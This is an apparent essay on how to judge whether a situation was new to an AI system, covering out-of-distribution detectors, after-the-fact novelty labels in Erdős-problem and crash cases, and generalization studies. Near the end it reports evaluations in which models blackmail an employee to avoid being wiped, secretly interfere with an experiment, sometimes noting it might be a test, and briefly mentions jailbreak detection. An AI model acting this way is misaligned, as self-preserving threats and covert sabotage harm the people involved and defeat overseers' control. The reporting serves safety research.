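Suppose 1 in 1,000 inputs in deployment is new, and a detector catches 95% of new inputs but also flags 5% of familiar ones. Only about 2% of its alarms would be right. On a benchmark with equal numbers of new and familiar inputs, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be right. For half of its alarms in deployment to be right, it would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 familiar inputs while still catching 95% of the new ones. The AUROC doesn't directly show whether a detector can do this, because it averages over all thresholds.

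An alarm multiplies the odds that an input is new by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so the resulting probability depends on the other evidence. If a search of the training data had already put the probability at 50%, an alarm would raise it to 95%. If the alarm is the only reason to think that the input was new, the probability is still 2%. A developer who picks an impressive success from a log of flagged inputs and calls it new usually has no evidence beyond the alarm.

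Both figures assume that the detector would flag 95% of new inputs of this kind. That rate comes from a benchmark, and the driving study shows how much worse detectors can perform on other kinds of new input.

### Detection in language models

A language model doesn't sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, so researchers look for unfamiliar inputs by measuring how well the model predicts the text or by examining its internal activity. The most common measure of prediction is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Researchers treat high perplexity as a sign of unfamiliar text.

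Perplexity has the same weakness for text that likelihood has for images. A random order number has high perplexity even in a routine customer email. A message that describes a new type of fraud in plain English may have low perplexity, because every sentence is ordinary. Perplexity is also closely related to the scores used in membership inference, and those scores often can't distinguish training texts from similar texts the model never trained on.

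Detectors based on internal activity may do better. Suresh and colleagues, who trained a small model on stories without typos, developed a score from their sparse autoencoder, the second network that breaks the model's activity into features. If x is the model's internal activity for a token, z the list of feature strengths and Dz the autoencoder's reconstruction of x, the score is

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ_i z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i),

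where s is the median reconstruction error on the training data and p_i is the share of training examples in which feature i is active. The first term is large when the autoencoder can't reproduce the activity. The second is large when rare features are active. A feature that is active in 1% of training examples gets a weight of log 99, or about 4.6, while one that is active in half of them gets a weight of 0.

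The researchers compared this score with the Mahalanobis distance and with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's predictions are. The table gives the AUROC for separating clean stories from stories with typos.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

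This is good evidence that the score can detect real novelty, because the model had almost certainly not trained on any typos. The score also varied with style. It averaged 528 for clean stories, 558 for modern poetry, 569 for stories with typos in half of the words, and 600 for Shakespeare.

The three scores often disagreed about which texts were unusual. The correlation between any two scores was below 0.09 in absolute value when 20% of the words had typos, and between 0.37 and 0.66 when 80% did. When texts differ only subtly from the training data, the three detectors can apparently measure nearly unrelated things.

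Even the excellent result for heavily misspelt text depends on the threshold. The researchers tried six thresholds, from 0.5 to 3 standard deviations above the average score of clean text, and the table shows three of them. The last column assumes that 1 text in 1,000 is misspelt.

| Threshold above the average | Clean texts flagged | Misspelt texts flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
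| 1 standard deviation | 14.8% | 100% | 0.7% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 99.8% | 4% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.2% | 88.6% | 31% |

The threshold of 2 standard deviations had the highest overall accuracy in the study, where neither kind of text was rare. In deployment, a developer might well prefer 3 standard deviations and accept that the detector misses more than a tenth of the misspelt texts. Suresh and colleagues note that the best threshold also depends on the type and strength of the shift, which a developer usually won't know beforehand.

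The results were weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the larger Meta model. Typos in 80% of the words raised its average score from 772 to 859, but the scores of clean and misspelt stories overlapped more than they did for the small model. The researchers think this is because Llama had probably trained on many typos. If so, the scores should overlap, because typos were not new to the model. However, the autoencoder had trained on chat conversations, so the score may partly have measured how much the stories differed from those conversations.

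They also applied the method to jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety training. A detector that counted the active features distinguished successful jailbreaks from unsuccessful ones with 68% accuracy. Suresh and colleagues interpret the successful prompts as further from what the model had learned. That is plausible, but they could not check whether Llama's training data contained similar prompts because they had no access to it. The same problem affects every detector for a large language model with undisclosed training data. To measure how often such a detector catches new inputs, a tester must first establish that some inputs are new without relying on the detector.

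## Labelling a scenario as new after the outcome is known

People often decide whether a scenario was new to an AI system only after they have learned how the system did. These post-hoc labels tend to depend on the result. A developer has a reason to call a scenario new whether the robot succeeds or fails, because a success then counts as generalization and a failure seems excusable. Critics have a reason to call it familiar, because they can then dismiss a success as memorization and treat a failure as a blunder in an ordinary situation.

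Someone who labels a scenario as new after the outcome is known need not be dishonest, because the standard of similarity is flexible. Suppose a delivery robot meets a child in a dragon costume riding a scooter at dusk. That scenario is almost certainly absent from the robot's training data, but if it is described as a small person moving along a pavement, it probably occurs there thousands of times. Both descriptions are accurate. Any scenario is new if the description is detailed enough and familiar if it is general enough, so someone who chooses the description afterwards can justify either label.

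### How labels change the statistics

Suppose a system has faced 100 borderline scenarios, which a reasonable person could call either new or familiar, and succeeded in 80 of them. The table shows what happens when three people each label all of them.

| Scenarios labelled new | Success rate in "new" scenarios | Success rate in "familiar" scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 40 successes and 10 failures | 80% | 80% |
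| 60 successes and 5 failures | 92% | 57% |
| 20 successes and 15 failures | 57% | 92% |

The first person's labels don't depend on the outcome. Although the system is the same in each case, the second person could announce that it succeeds in 92% of new scenarios, and the third that it is 92% reliable in the conditions it was trained for.

Even unbiased reviewers can produce misleading results if they look only at successes. Suppose that a company reviews 200 successes, all of them in ordinary scenarios, and that its reviewers wrongly label 5% of ordinary scenarios as new. They will find about

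200 × 0.05 = 10

apparent feats of generalization. The chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.95^200, or more than 99.99%. If the log also contains two successes in scenarios that really were new, and the reviewers recognize both, then 10 of their 12 examples are still false.

An error rate of 5% may be optimistic. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data, their judge missed 30% of one kind of semantic duplicate. A reviewer who misses a duplicate will label a familiar problem as new.

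### Google DeepMind's Erdős study

The best-documented example of labelling after the fact comes from mathematics. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems scattered across his papers. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved.

A problem could be listed as "open" just because nobody had reported its solution to the site. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open at the end of October 2025. Using GPT-5, they found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved, and noteworthy partial results on ten more.

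In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on 700 problems that the site listed as open. An automatic check of the proofs narrowed down the answers, and human experts graded 200 of them. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 meaningfully correct. The difference can be subtle. For example, Aletheia correctly answered one question that the site had copied faithfully from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts then found that Erdős had misstated it there.

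Aletheia worked out eight of the 13 solutions itself and found the other five in the literature. The number counted as new fell to five and then to four as people found earlier solutions. After seeing the results, Feng and colleagues sorted the solutions into four categories.

| Category | What happened | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous solution | Aletheia solved the problem, and nobody has found an earlier solution | 2 |
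| Partial solution | Aletheia was the first to answer one of the problem's questions correctly | 2 |
| Independent rediscovery | Aletheia worked out a solution, and people later found an earlier one | 4 |
| Literature identification | Aletheia found a solution that was already in the literature | 5 |

The earlier solutions were often in places where a mathematician might not look. One problem was whether two products of certain binomial coefficients can be equal in only finitely many ways. Aletheia found infinitely many, but candidates for China's 2012 Mathematical Olympiad team had already done so in a selection test that included essentially the same question. The answer to another problem followed from a theorem that Erdős had published with a co-author in 1977, before he posed the question. People on social media briefly celebrated this as the first Erdős problem solved entirely by AI.

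Nine of the 13 solutions (69%) had predecessors, but the share of all 700 problems that had already been solved could be much smaller. Suppose that 36 of the 700 had forgotten solutions, and that Aletheia solved nine of these and four of the other 664. Already solved problems would then make up 5% of the list but 69% of the successes. Problems with forgotten solutions tend to be easier than really open ones, so anyone who selects an AI system's successes will select many of them. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed "open" through obscurity rather than difficulty.

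### Subconscious plagiarism

When an earlier solution turned up, the researchers read the log of Aletheia's reasoning to check whether the agent had retrieved it. If it had not, they called the result an independent rediscovery. But a log shows only what the agent accessed at run time. The model could have learned the solution in training and reproduced it without naming a source, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

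They thought this very likely for a problem about how many different distances a set of points must contain. Two mathematicians had solved it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked the question. Aletheia's log has no record of it opening that paper, but has many references to the sequel, which has nearly the same title and authors.

For this reason, and because more predecessors may turn up, Feng and colleagues call their count an upper bound on novelty.

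The most recent change to the count shows that a result can be new to a model without being new to mathematics. Within a week of the paper's release, Wouter van Doorn pointed out that one of Aletheia's five apparently new solutions used the same construction as a comment he had posted under a different problem on 20 November 2025. Feng and colleagues checked the log and found that Aletheia had not opened that page. The comment was also posted after the base model's knowledge cut-off. They relabelled the solution as an independent rediscovery.

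That was the right decision about who deserves credit. But van Doorn's comment has little bearing on what Aletheia can do without having seen the answer, because the comment was probably not in the training data. A better reason for doubt is that, according to Feng and colleagues, the argument is well known to experts and at the level of an exercise for graduate students, so the model may well have learned it from other sources.

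### Unsolved problems as evidence of novelty

The harder people have looked for a solution to an unsolved problem, the better evidence of novelty a solution is. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was found with the company's AI, Claude. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, and a correct proof carried a $1 million prize (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). They had also proved hundreds of theorems that assume the hypothesis is true (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*), and anyone who worked on those theorems would have had a strong reason to notice a proof.

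An existing solution is more likely to be missed when few people have looked at the problem. As a rough calculation, suppose three people have looked seriously at an obscure problem, and each had a 30% chance of finding an existing solution. The chance that all three missed it is 0.7³, or 34%. If 1,000 people have looked at a famous problem, and each had only a 1% chance of finding an existing solution, the chance that all of them missed it is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Experts' searches are not really independent, since they read the same journals, but the difference is still very large.

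Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased research version of Claude had attempted the hypothesis and failed, although it improved a longstanding bound on a related problem. This is further, though weak, evidence that Claude had not trained on a complete proof, since a model that had might have done better. But models often fail to reproduce texts they have trained on, and the version that succeeded in November may have had different training data.

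A model may have drawn on private sources even when no solution has been published. When OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, people asked whether its models could have used data from two mathematicians working on a similar breakthrough, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Even if the answer is no, a literature search could not have shown it, because drafts and chatbot conversations can enter training data without appearing in a journal.

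### New results and new techniques

The Riemann hypothesis was one of the most familiar problems in mathematics, and Claude's training data almost certainly contained a vast amount of writing about it. The result was new in that nobody had proved it before, but that doesn't show whether the techniques were new.

Many of the techniques in the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis were not new. On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof appeared to use "the full power of modern developments" in two large areas of number theory. One tool listed in an online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, is the theta lift, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. The proof links about √x of these lifts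 in a chain, where x is the size of the numbers under study. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting a chain of that length and expected the idea to astonish other mathematicians. The individual lifts were therefore familiar, but the way the proof combines them may well be new.

It will take time to find out how much of the proof is new in this sense. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. By the next day, the organizations responsible for Lean had confirmed that the proof was correct. Lean can check that a step is valid, but not that nobody has used it before. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) argues that a proof can now exist before its author understands it, and concludes that the work on RH can now begin.

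The four Erdős solutions that still count as new are much more modest. One follows quickly from a known theorem about how often points can lie on curves. The researchers had to correct Aletheia's citation of the theorem, which gave the wrong exponents and attributed it to a paper they could not find. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes another Erdős problem, solved with GPT-5.2 Pro, as open but minor and says that known methods were enough to solve it. In such cases the result is new, but the solver needed only to recognize that a standard tool applied.

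### The crash in Tempe

For failures, an accident investigation can serve a similar purpose to a literature search. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

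The details of this scenario could easily make it sound extraordinary. It was dark, and the woman was walking a bicycle across the road in front of an approaching car. The car's software never recognized her as a pedestrian. It detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, with several other changes along the way.

But the NTSB observed that pedestrians regularly cross the road away from crosswalks, and that a company testing cars in a city should expect it. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The people supervising the cars from the driver's seat said they occasionally met pedestrians crossing in the middle of a block, and Uber had trained them for it.

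The gap was in the design of the software. To predict where an object would go, the system gave it a likely goal, such as following its lane, but it had no such goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the woman's path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of where she had been. Fortune (2019) quoted the NTSB's earlier, blunter wording that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

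So the scenario was ordinary on the road and familiar to Uber's staff, but the design did not properly account for it. More training examples might not have prevented the crash, because the rule that discarded the tracking history would have remained. The software had a category for unknown objects, which Boult and colleagues would call a state reserved for unfamiliar inputs, but it treated objects in that category as stationary.

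Calling the scenario new would have hidden all of this. It would also have been a poor excuse, since a developer can foresee a scenario without having examples of it. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was that the supervising driver was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks was one of the contributing factors.

### Criteria fixed in advance

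The most important remedy for biased labels is to set the criteria before anyone knows the outcome. A developer can't list every scenario that a deployed system will meet, but it can specify in advance the version, the data, the standard of similarity, how to describe a scenario and how thoroughly to search for a match. For the delivery robot, the rule might be that a description includes only what affects where the robot should go and how fast. Under that rule, the description would include the scooter but probably not the dragon costume.

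But rules written in advance fit some cases badly. After Aletheia solved one of the distance problems, the researchers found essentially the same result in a 2014 blog post, though the post had not covered one possible arrangement of points. Under a rule that counts only complete earlier solutions, Aletheia's solution would have been new. Feng and colleagues classified it as a rediscovery, which seems more sensible. But people who allow themselves such exceptions can also make them when it suits them. It is probably best to publish the rule's label and explain any disagreement separately.

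### Raters who do not know the outcome

Someone who knows that a car crashed will find it hard to judge impartially how unusual the road was. The developer can give raters only the record of the scenario up to the moment when the system had to act. The raters should receive successes and failures in random order, including some scenarios that the developer already knows were new or familiar to the system, so that the developer can measure how often the raters make mistakes.

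If two raters make errors independently and each wrongly labels 5% of ordinary scenarios as new, both will mislabel the same scenario only 0.25% of the time. Among 200 successes on ordinary scenarios, they would both label an average of 0.5 as new, compared with 10 for a single rater. In practice the improvement will be smaller, because raters tend to miss the same duplicates.

Blind rating takes extra staff and time, and it isn't always possible, because raters may remember a well-publicized accident. In mathematics, hiding the answer can also make the search worse, because a proof often contains the technical terms that lead to earlier work. The 1981 remark didn't mention Erdős, so a rater who searched only for his question could easily have missed it. One solution is to have raters record a first label without seeing the answer, then show them the answer and let them search again. If they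 change the label, both versions stay on record.

### The same standard for successes and failures

Whoever labels the scenarios should search just as hard for precedents when the system fails as when it succeeds. Otherwise the success rates in new and familiar scenarios can't be compared. In the Erdős study, comparing Aletheia's success rate on open problems with its rate on already solved ones would require searching the literature for earlier solutions to the hundreds of problems on which it failed. Few mathematicians would want to spend months doing that. Checking a random sample of the failures would take less work, but it would give a less precise answer.

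### A published denominator

Readers also need to know how many attempts the successes came from. Feng and colleagues deserve credit for reporting four apparently new solutions out of 700 problems, a rate of about 0.6%. A paper that presented only the four proofs would give a very different impression.

To publish a denominator, a company must record every attempt, including failures, and decide what counts as an attempt. Four out of the 200 answers that people graded is 2%, but four out of all 700 problems is about 0.6%. For a deployed system, the denominator could be every trip, every hour of use or every scenario that a reviewer looked at, so the company should choose one before it counts the successes.

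### Labels that can change

Labels must stay open to revision, because someone may find a precedent years later. Feng and colleagues changed their paper within days of van Doorn's discovery.

Papers continue to repeat old labels after they have been revised. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, repeats the earlier count of five new solutions and eight existing ones, although the sections of Feng and colleagues' revised paper list four and nine. The discrepancy is understandable, because the revised paper's abstract still gives five and eight. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, from November 2026, gives the lower figure of four new solutions. Such confusion would be easier to avoid if each label included a date and a description of the search behind it, for example "no earlier solution found in journals, contest archives or blogs as of 5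 February 2026".

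## From a new scenario to a claim of generalization

If a scenario was new to a system and the system handled it correctly, then by definition the system generalized. But people who cite such a success usually want to predict how the system will do in other new scenarios, and that depends on why it succeeded in this one.

### Other explanations for a success

The scenario may simply have been easy. In CartPole, a program that still assumed the old gravity kept the pole balanced, so its success didn't show that it could adapt. A tester can check for this by giving the scenario to a much simpler system, such as a fixed rule or a program that copies the answer from the most similar training case. If the simple system also succeeds, the complex system's success is weak evidence that it can do more than the simple one.

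The system may also have used a shortcut, a cue that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't determine it. For example, when a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, it can often guess from how many words they share. Researchers built the HANS test set to expose such guesses. "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", although the words are the same. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model OPT on examples from the MultiNLI dataset. The version with 30 billion parameters scored 86.8% on a different dataset, SNLI, but only 59.3% on HANS, where random guessing would score 50%. A test can control for a shortcut by including cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

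Third, the system may have recombined familiar parts. This is real generalization, but it supports predictions only about other combinations of those parts. Researchers can control for this by training similar models with the combination or one of its parts left out. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) did this with CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. They tested whether models could recognize sketches of certain objects after training on photographs of them.

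| Training images | Accuracy on the sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other objects that were possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Training on sketches of unrelated objects helped, so the models could partly combine what they had learned about sketches with what they had learned about the objects. But they were less accurate than the model trained on sketches of the tested objects. Adding sketches of other possible answers made the results slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues suspect that the model learns a shortcut, assuming that a sketch always shows an object it has already seen as a sketch.

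Help at run time is easier to test for, because the tester can run the system again without it. Such help can have a large effect even when it contains no information about the task. For example, different settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognizes that it is in a test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put models in a simulated AI laboratory where they had a reason to interfere with an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the situation might be a test in 12 of 20 runs. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These runs are too few to show whether suspecting a test changed its behavior, and a model may recognize a test without saying so in writing. A better control would be to compare behavior across pairs of scenarios that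 differ only in how realistic they look.

### Performance against distance

A system's success rate in "new" scenarios depends heavily on how new they are. Suppose a system succeeds in 90% of scenarios close to its training data, 60% of those at a medium distance and 30% of those far away. If a test set has 80% close, 15% medium and 5% distant scenarios, the system scores 82.5%. If the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%, it scores 51%. Both test sets could exclude everything in the training data, so a developer could describe either score as performance in new scenarios.

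A curve of success rate against distance from the training data avoids this problem. Someone who knows how far away the next scenario is can use the curve to estimate the chance of success. If the curve is level, the system has probably learned something that doesn't depend on having similar examples, while a steep fall suggests that it relies on them.

A level curve can mislead if the distance measure ignores what matters, and a falling curve can mislead if the distant scenarios happen to be harder. To rule out a difference in difficulty, a tester needs to take a method that doesn't rely on the training data and run it on scenarios at every distance.

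For language models, researchers can often rank scenarios only roughly by their distance from the training data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on bad career advice and asked it 44 other questions. Bad answers were generally most frequent on questions about safety and harm, which the paper considers closer to the training set. They were less frequent, but still common, on questions about the model's worldview and everyday relationships. This suggests that bad answers become less frequent with distance, but three categories sorted by judgement give only a very coarse curve.

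### Runs N' Poses

A much more detailed curve comes from biochemistry. Many drugs work by attaching to a pocket in a protein, and several AI models now predict the protein's shape and the position, or pose, of the attached molecule, called a ligand. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models on their Runs N' Poses benchmark, which contains 2,600 protein–ligand systems that became public after the models' training cut-off of 30 September 2021.

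For each system, the researchers looked for the most similar one in the training data. They measured similarity by multiplying two scores, one for how much of the pocket matched and one for how well the two ligands overlapped in shape and chemical features. If 80% of the pocket matched and the ligands' overlap score was 50%, the similarity was 40 out of 100. A prediction counted as a success if the ligand's atoms were, by a standard average, within 2 ångströms of their true positions and the ligand's contacts with the protein were accurate.

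All four models did worse as similarity to the training data fell. Although every system came after the cut-off, 75% of the ligands had a similarity above 50. In PoseBusters, an older benchmark that developers often use, 87% of the systems were above 50. A test set chosen by date can therefore consist mostly of cases close to the training data.

An average over the whole benchmark hides how badly the models do on distant cases. *Pearl* (2025) reports a success rate of 74.4% for AlphaFold3, one of the four models. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that, of 90 ligands with a similarity below 20, AlphaFold3 succeeded on 26 (29%), the newer ESMFold2 on 25 and Protenix on 19. The two papers scored success differently, so only part of the gap is due to distance. Distant cases have little effect on the average because there are so few of them. In the version of the benchmark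 on Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page, only 76 of 2,073 systems are in the least similar group.

Škrinjar and colleagues also checked several rival explanations. To test whether distant cases were harder, they gave a conventional physics-based program each protein's true shape and the location of its pocket. The program placed ligands about equally well at every level of similarity, so distant ligands were not intrinsically harder to place. The exact shapes of the proteins in distant cases might still have been harder to predict, since the program's success rate fell with distance when it used AlphaFold3's predicted shapes.

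Copying the ligand's position from the most similar training case worked nearly as well as AlphaFold3 on systems close to the training data, especially when success depended only on the 2-ångström criterion. Nobody could use this method in practice, because finding the most similar case required knowing the true answer. But it shows that AlphaFold3 needed little more than memorization of its training data to do well on these systems.

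AlphaFold3 can also use known protein structures at run time. Turning this off made no significant difference, as the researchers expected, since the model doesn't use the ligands in those structures.

Familiar ligands explained many of the successes far from the training data. Some ligands, such as the helper molecules that many enzymes need, appear often in the training data, bound to different proteins. When the researchers excluded ligands with 100 or more close relatives in the training data, the success rate fell more steadily with distance from that data.

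The newer model Boltz-2 had more than 25,000 additional structures in its training data, so more of the test systems were close to that data. But Boltz-2 and its predecessor did about equally well on systems that were equally far from their own training data. More data can therefore raise a model's average score by leaving fewer new cases in the test, without improving the model's performance on new cases.

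Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorize poses. That seems fair for most drug-like molecules, although the models still succeed on 29% of the least similar cases.

### Removing test-like images from CLIP's training data

A curve shows only a correlation, so a stronger test is to remove the similar training data and retrain the model. Two papers by overlapping teams did this with CLIP and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

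CLIP recognizes objects in sketches and paintings far better than older models trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. But CLIP trains on hundreds of millions of web images, including many sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first plotted CLIP's accuracy on a set of test sketches against each sketch's similarity to the nearest training image. Accuracy was about 35% for the least similar sketches and up to 69% for those with near-duplicates in the training data.

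The researchers then removed the 8.3 million training images, out of about 200 million, that were more similar to a test sketch than the closest ImageNet image was. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy as CLIP on photographs would have scored only about 14% on the sketches, so the similar images accounted for about 5 points of a 36-point advantage. The researchers concluded that similarity to the test images was not the main reason for CLIP's success.

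However, this procedure removed a sketch of a dog only if it closely resembled a test sketch, so other sketches stayed in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images in one of the earlier paper's reduced training sets were still sketches, paintings or similar pictures.

They labelled thousands of images by hand and trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions. This gave them a training set of 57 million natural images, which they compared with a random sample of the same size from the original collection. The table gives CLIP's average accuracy on test sets from which they had also removed images of the wrong kind.

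| Training data (57 million images) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The ratio between the first and last models was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so the researchers expect the result to hold at larger scales. The 2024 paper says it directly challenges the earlier conclusion.

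The first experiment supports the claim that CLIP can recognize a sketch without having trained on a very similar one. The second shows that much of this ability depends on having trained on other renditions. Without them, CLIP still got 17.8% right, which is far better than guessing. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers set the classifier so that about 98% of the images it accepted as natural really were, which could leave about a million non-natural images among the 57 million.

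### Outlier scores and accuracy

When retraining is too expensive, an evaluator might instead use an out-of-distribution detector and treat success on flagged inputs as generalization. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested how closely a detector's flags tracked accuracy in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained 50 copies of a classifier to recognize ten types of target in simulated radar images with heavy artificial noise. The detector used the nearest-neighbour distance in the network's features, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of familiar images. The table gives the range over the four copies they examined most closely.

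| Test images | Flagged as outliers | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The detector flagged the noise-free simulated images far more often than the first set of real images, yet the classifiers did much better on the simulated ones. On the images from a steeper angle, the copy with the most outliers was the most accurate. Across all 50 copies, the share of unflagged images correlated significantly with accuracy on only one of the four radar test sets, where the correlation was just 0.36.

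The noise-free images were probably flagged because the training images were so noisy. Removing noise should make a target easier to recognize, so an input can differ greatly from the training data and be easier as a result. Success on such an input is poor evidence that the system can handle difficult new inputs.

The flags did help to identify less reliable predictions among the real images from similar angles. The four copies classified 52–78% of the flagged images correctly and 76–92% of the others. But the flags could not show which of two sets the model would do better on.

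### Whether one shifted test predicts another

A system that succeeds under all of these controls may still fail on a different kind of novelty. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo 2, on MultiNLI or SNLI, then tested them on seven other datasets for similar tasks. The best version of OPT trained on SNLI scored 86.0% on MultiNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would score 50%. A researcher who had tested it only on MultiNLI would have concluded that the model generalized well.

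Models that have learned the familiar task better will often do better on all the other datasets too, which makes results on different tests look more closely related than they are. To correct for this, the researchers recorded each model's scores at many points during fine-tuning. They estimated a function f that predicts the score on a shifted test from the score on the familiar data, and calculated the difference at each point t:

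e_t = (score on the shifted test at t) − f(score on the familiar data at t).

Suppose a model's familiar score predicts 70% on test A and 60% on test B, but the model scores 75% and 57%. The differences are +5 and −3 percentage points. If we measure these differences throughout fine-tuning, the correlation between them shows whether the two scores rise and fall together for reasons other than general progress.

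The same two tests could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations did not become stronger in larger models. Success on one shifted test therefore did not reliably predict success on others.

The study is limited to a single task and models with at most 32 billion parameters, and attempts to find out whether the models had trained on the test sets were mostly inconclusive. It compares the same model at different points in fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly show whether the best model on one test tends to be the best on another. Still, it gives a good reason to use several tests with different kinds of shift before making a general claim.

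### Teaching Claude Why

Safety training has to generalize, because developers can't train a model on every situation in which it might do harm. The best-known test of this is Anthropic's blackmail evaluation. A model working with a fictional company's email learns that the company is about to wipe it and that Kyle, the employee responsible, is having an affair. The model can accept the decision or threaten to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancels the plan. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, earlier Claude models chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

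*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer account of the same research, describes how the researchers tried to stop this. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or a smaller model. They measured how often a model misbehaved in three tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the tests. They had Claude generate the scenarios and kept only the responses in which the model behaved well. This reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions to think about ethics, and removed those instructions before training. The new responses included reasons for behaving well, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

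They also built a very different dataset, in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for help and the model responds only with thoughtful advice. In the tests, the model faces the dilemma itself and can act.

| Additional training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour with better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
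| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice conversations | 3 million | about 1% |

So the advice conversations worked as well as 28 times as much data resembling the test. The model trained on the conversations also did better on a separate automated assessment of a wider range of misbehaviour.

The quality of the answers was essential. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The users' questions stayed the same, so this control rules out the explanation that any extra training on conversations about dilemmas would have worked.

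### Why the same examples can teach different lessons

A model can learn to behave well in test-like scenarios without learning a rule that applies elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be an example. After Anthropic trained it on such scenarios, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from that training. Similarly, the gains from semantic duplicates mostly did not extend beyond the benchmark.

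Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Model Spec Midtraining* with an experiment on cheese preferences. They trained two copies of a small language model on documents that explained the same preferences in different ways. One set said that the preferred cheeses were affordable, and the other linked them to American values. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the other copy favoured more pro-American political positions.

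The conversations were consistent with both lessons, so good behaviour in similar scenarios could not show which one a model had learned. The explanations determined which lesson the model learned, and this may be why better reasoning helped in Anthropic's experiments.

### How new the blackmail scenario was

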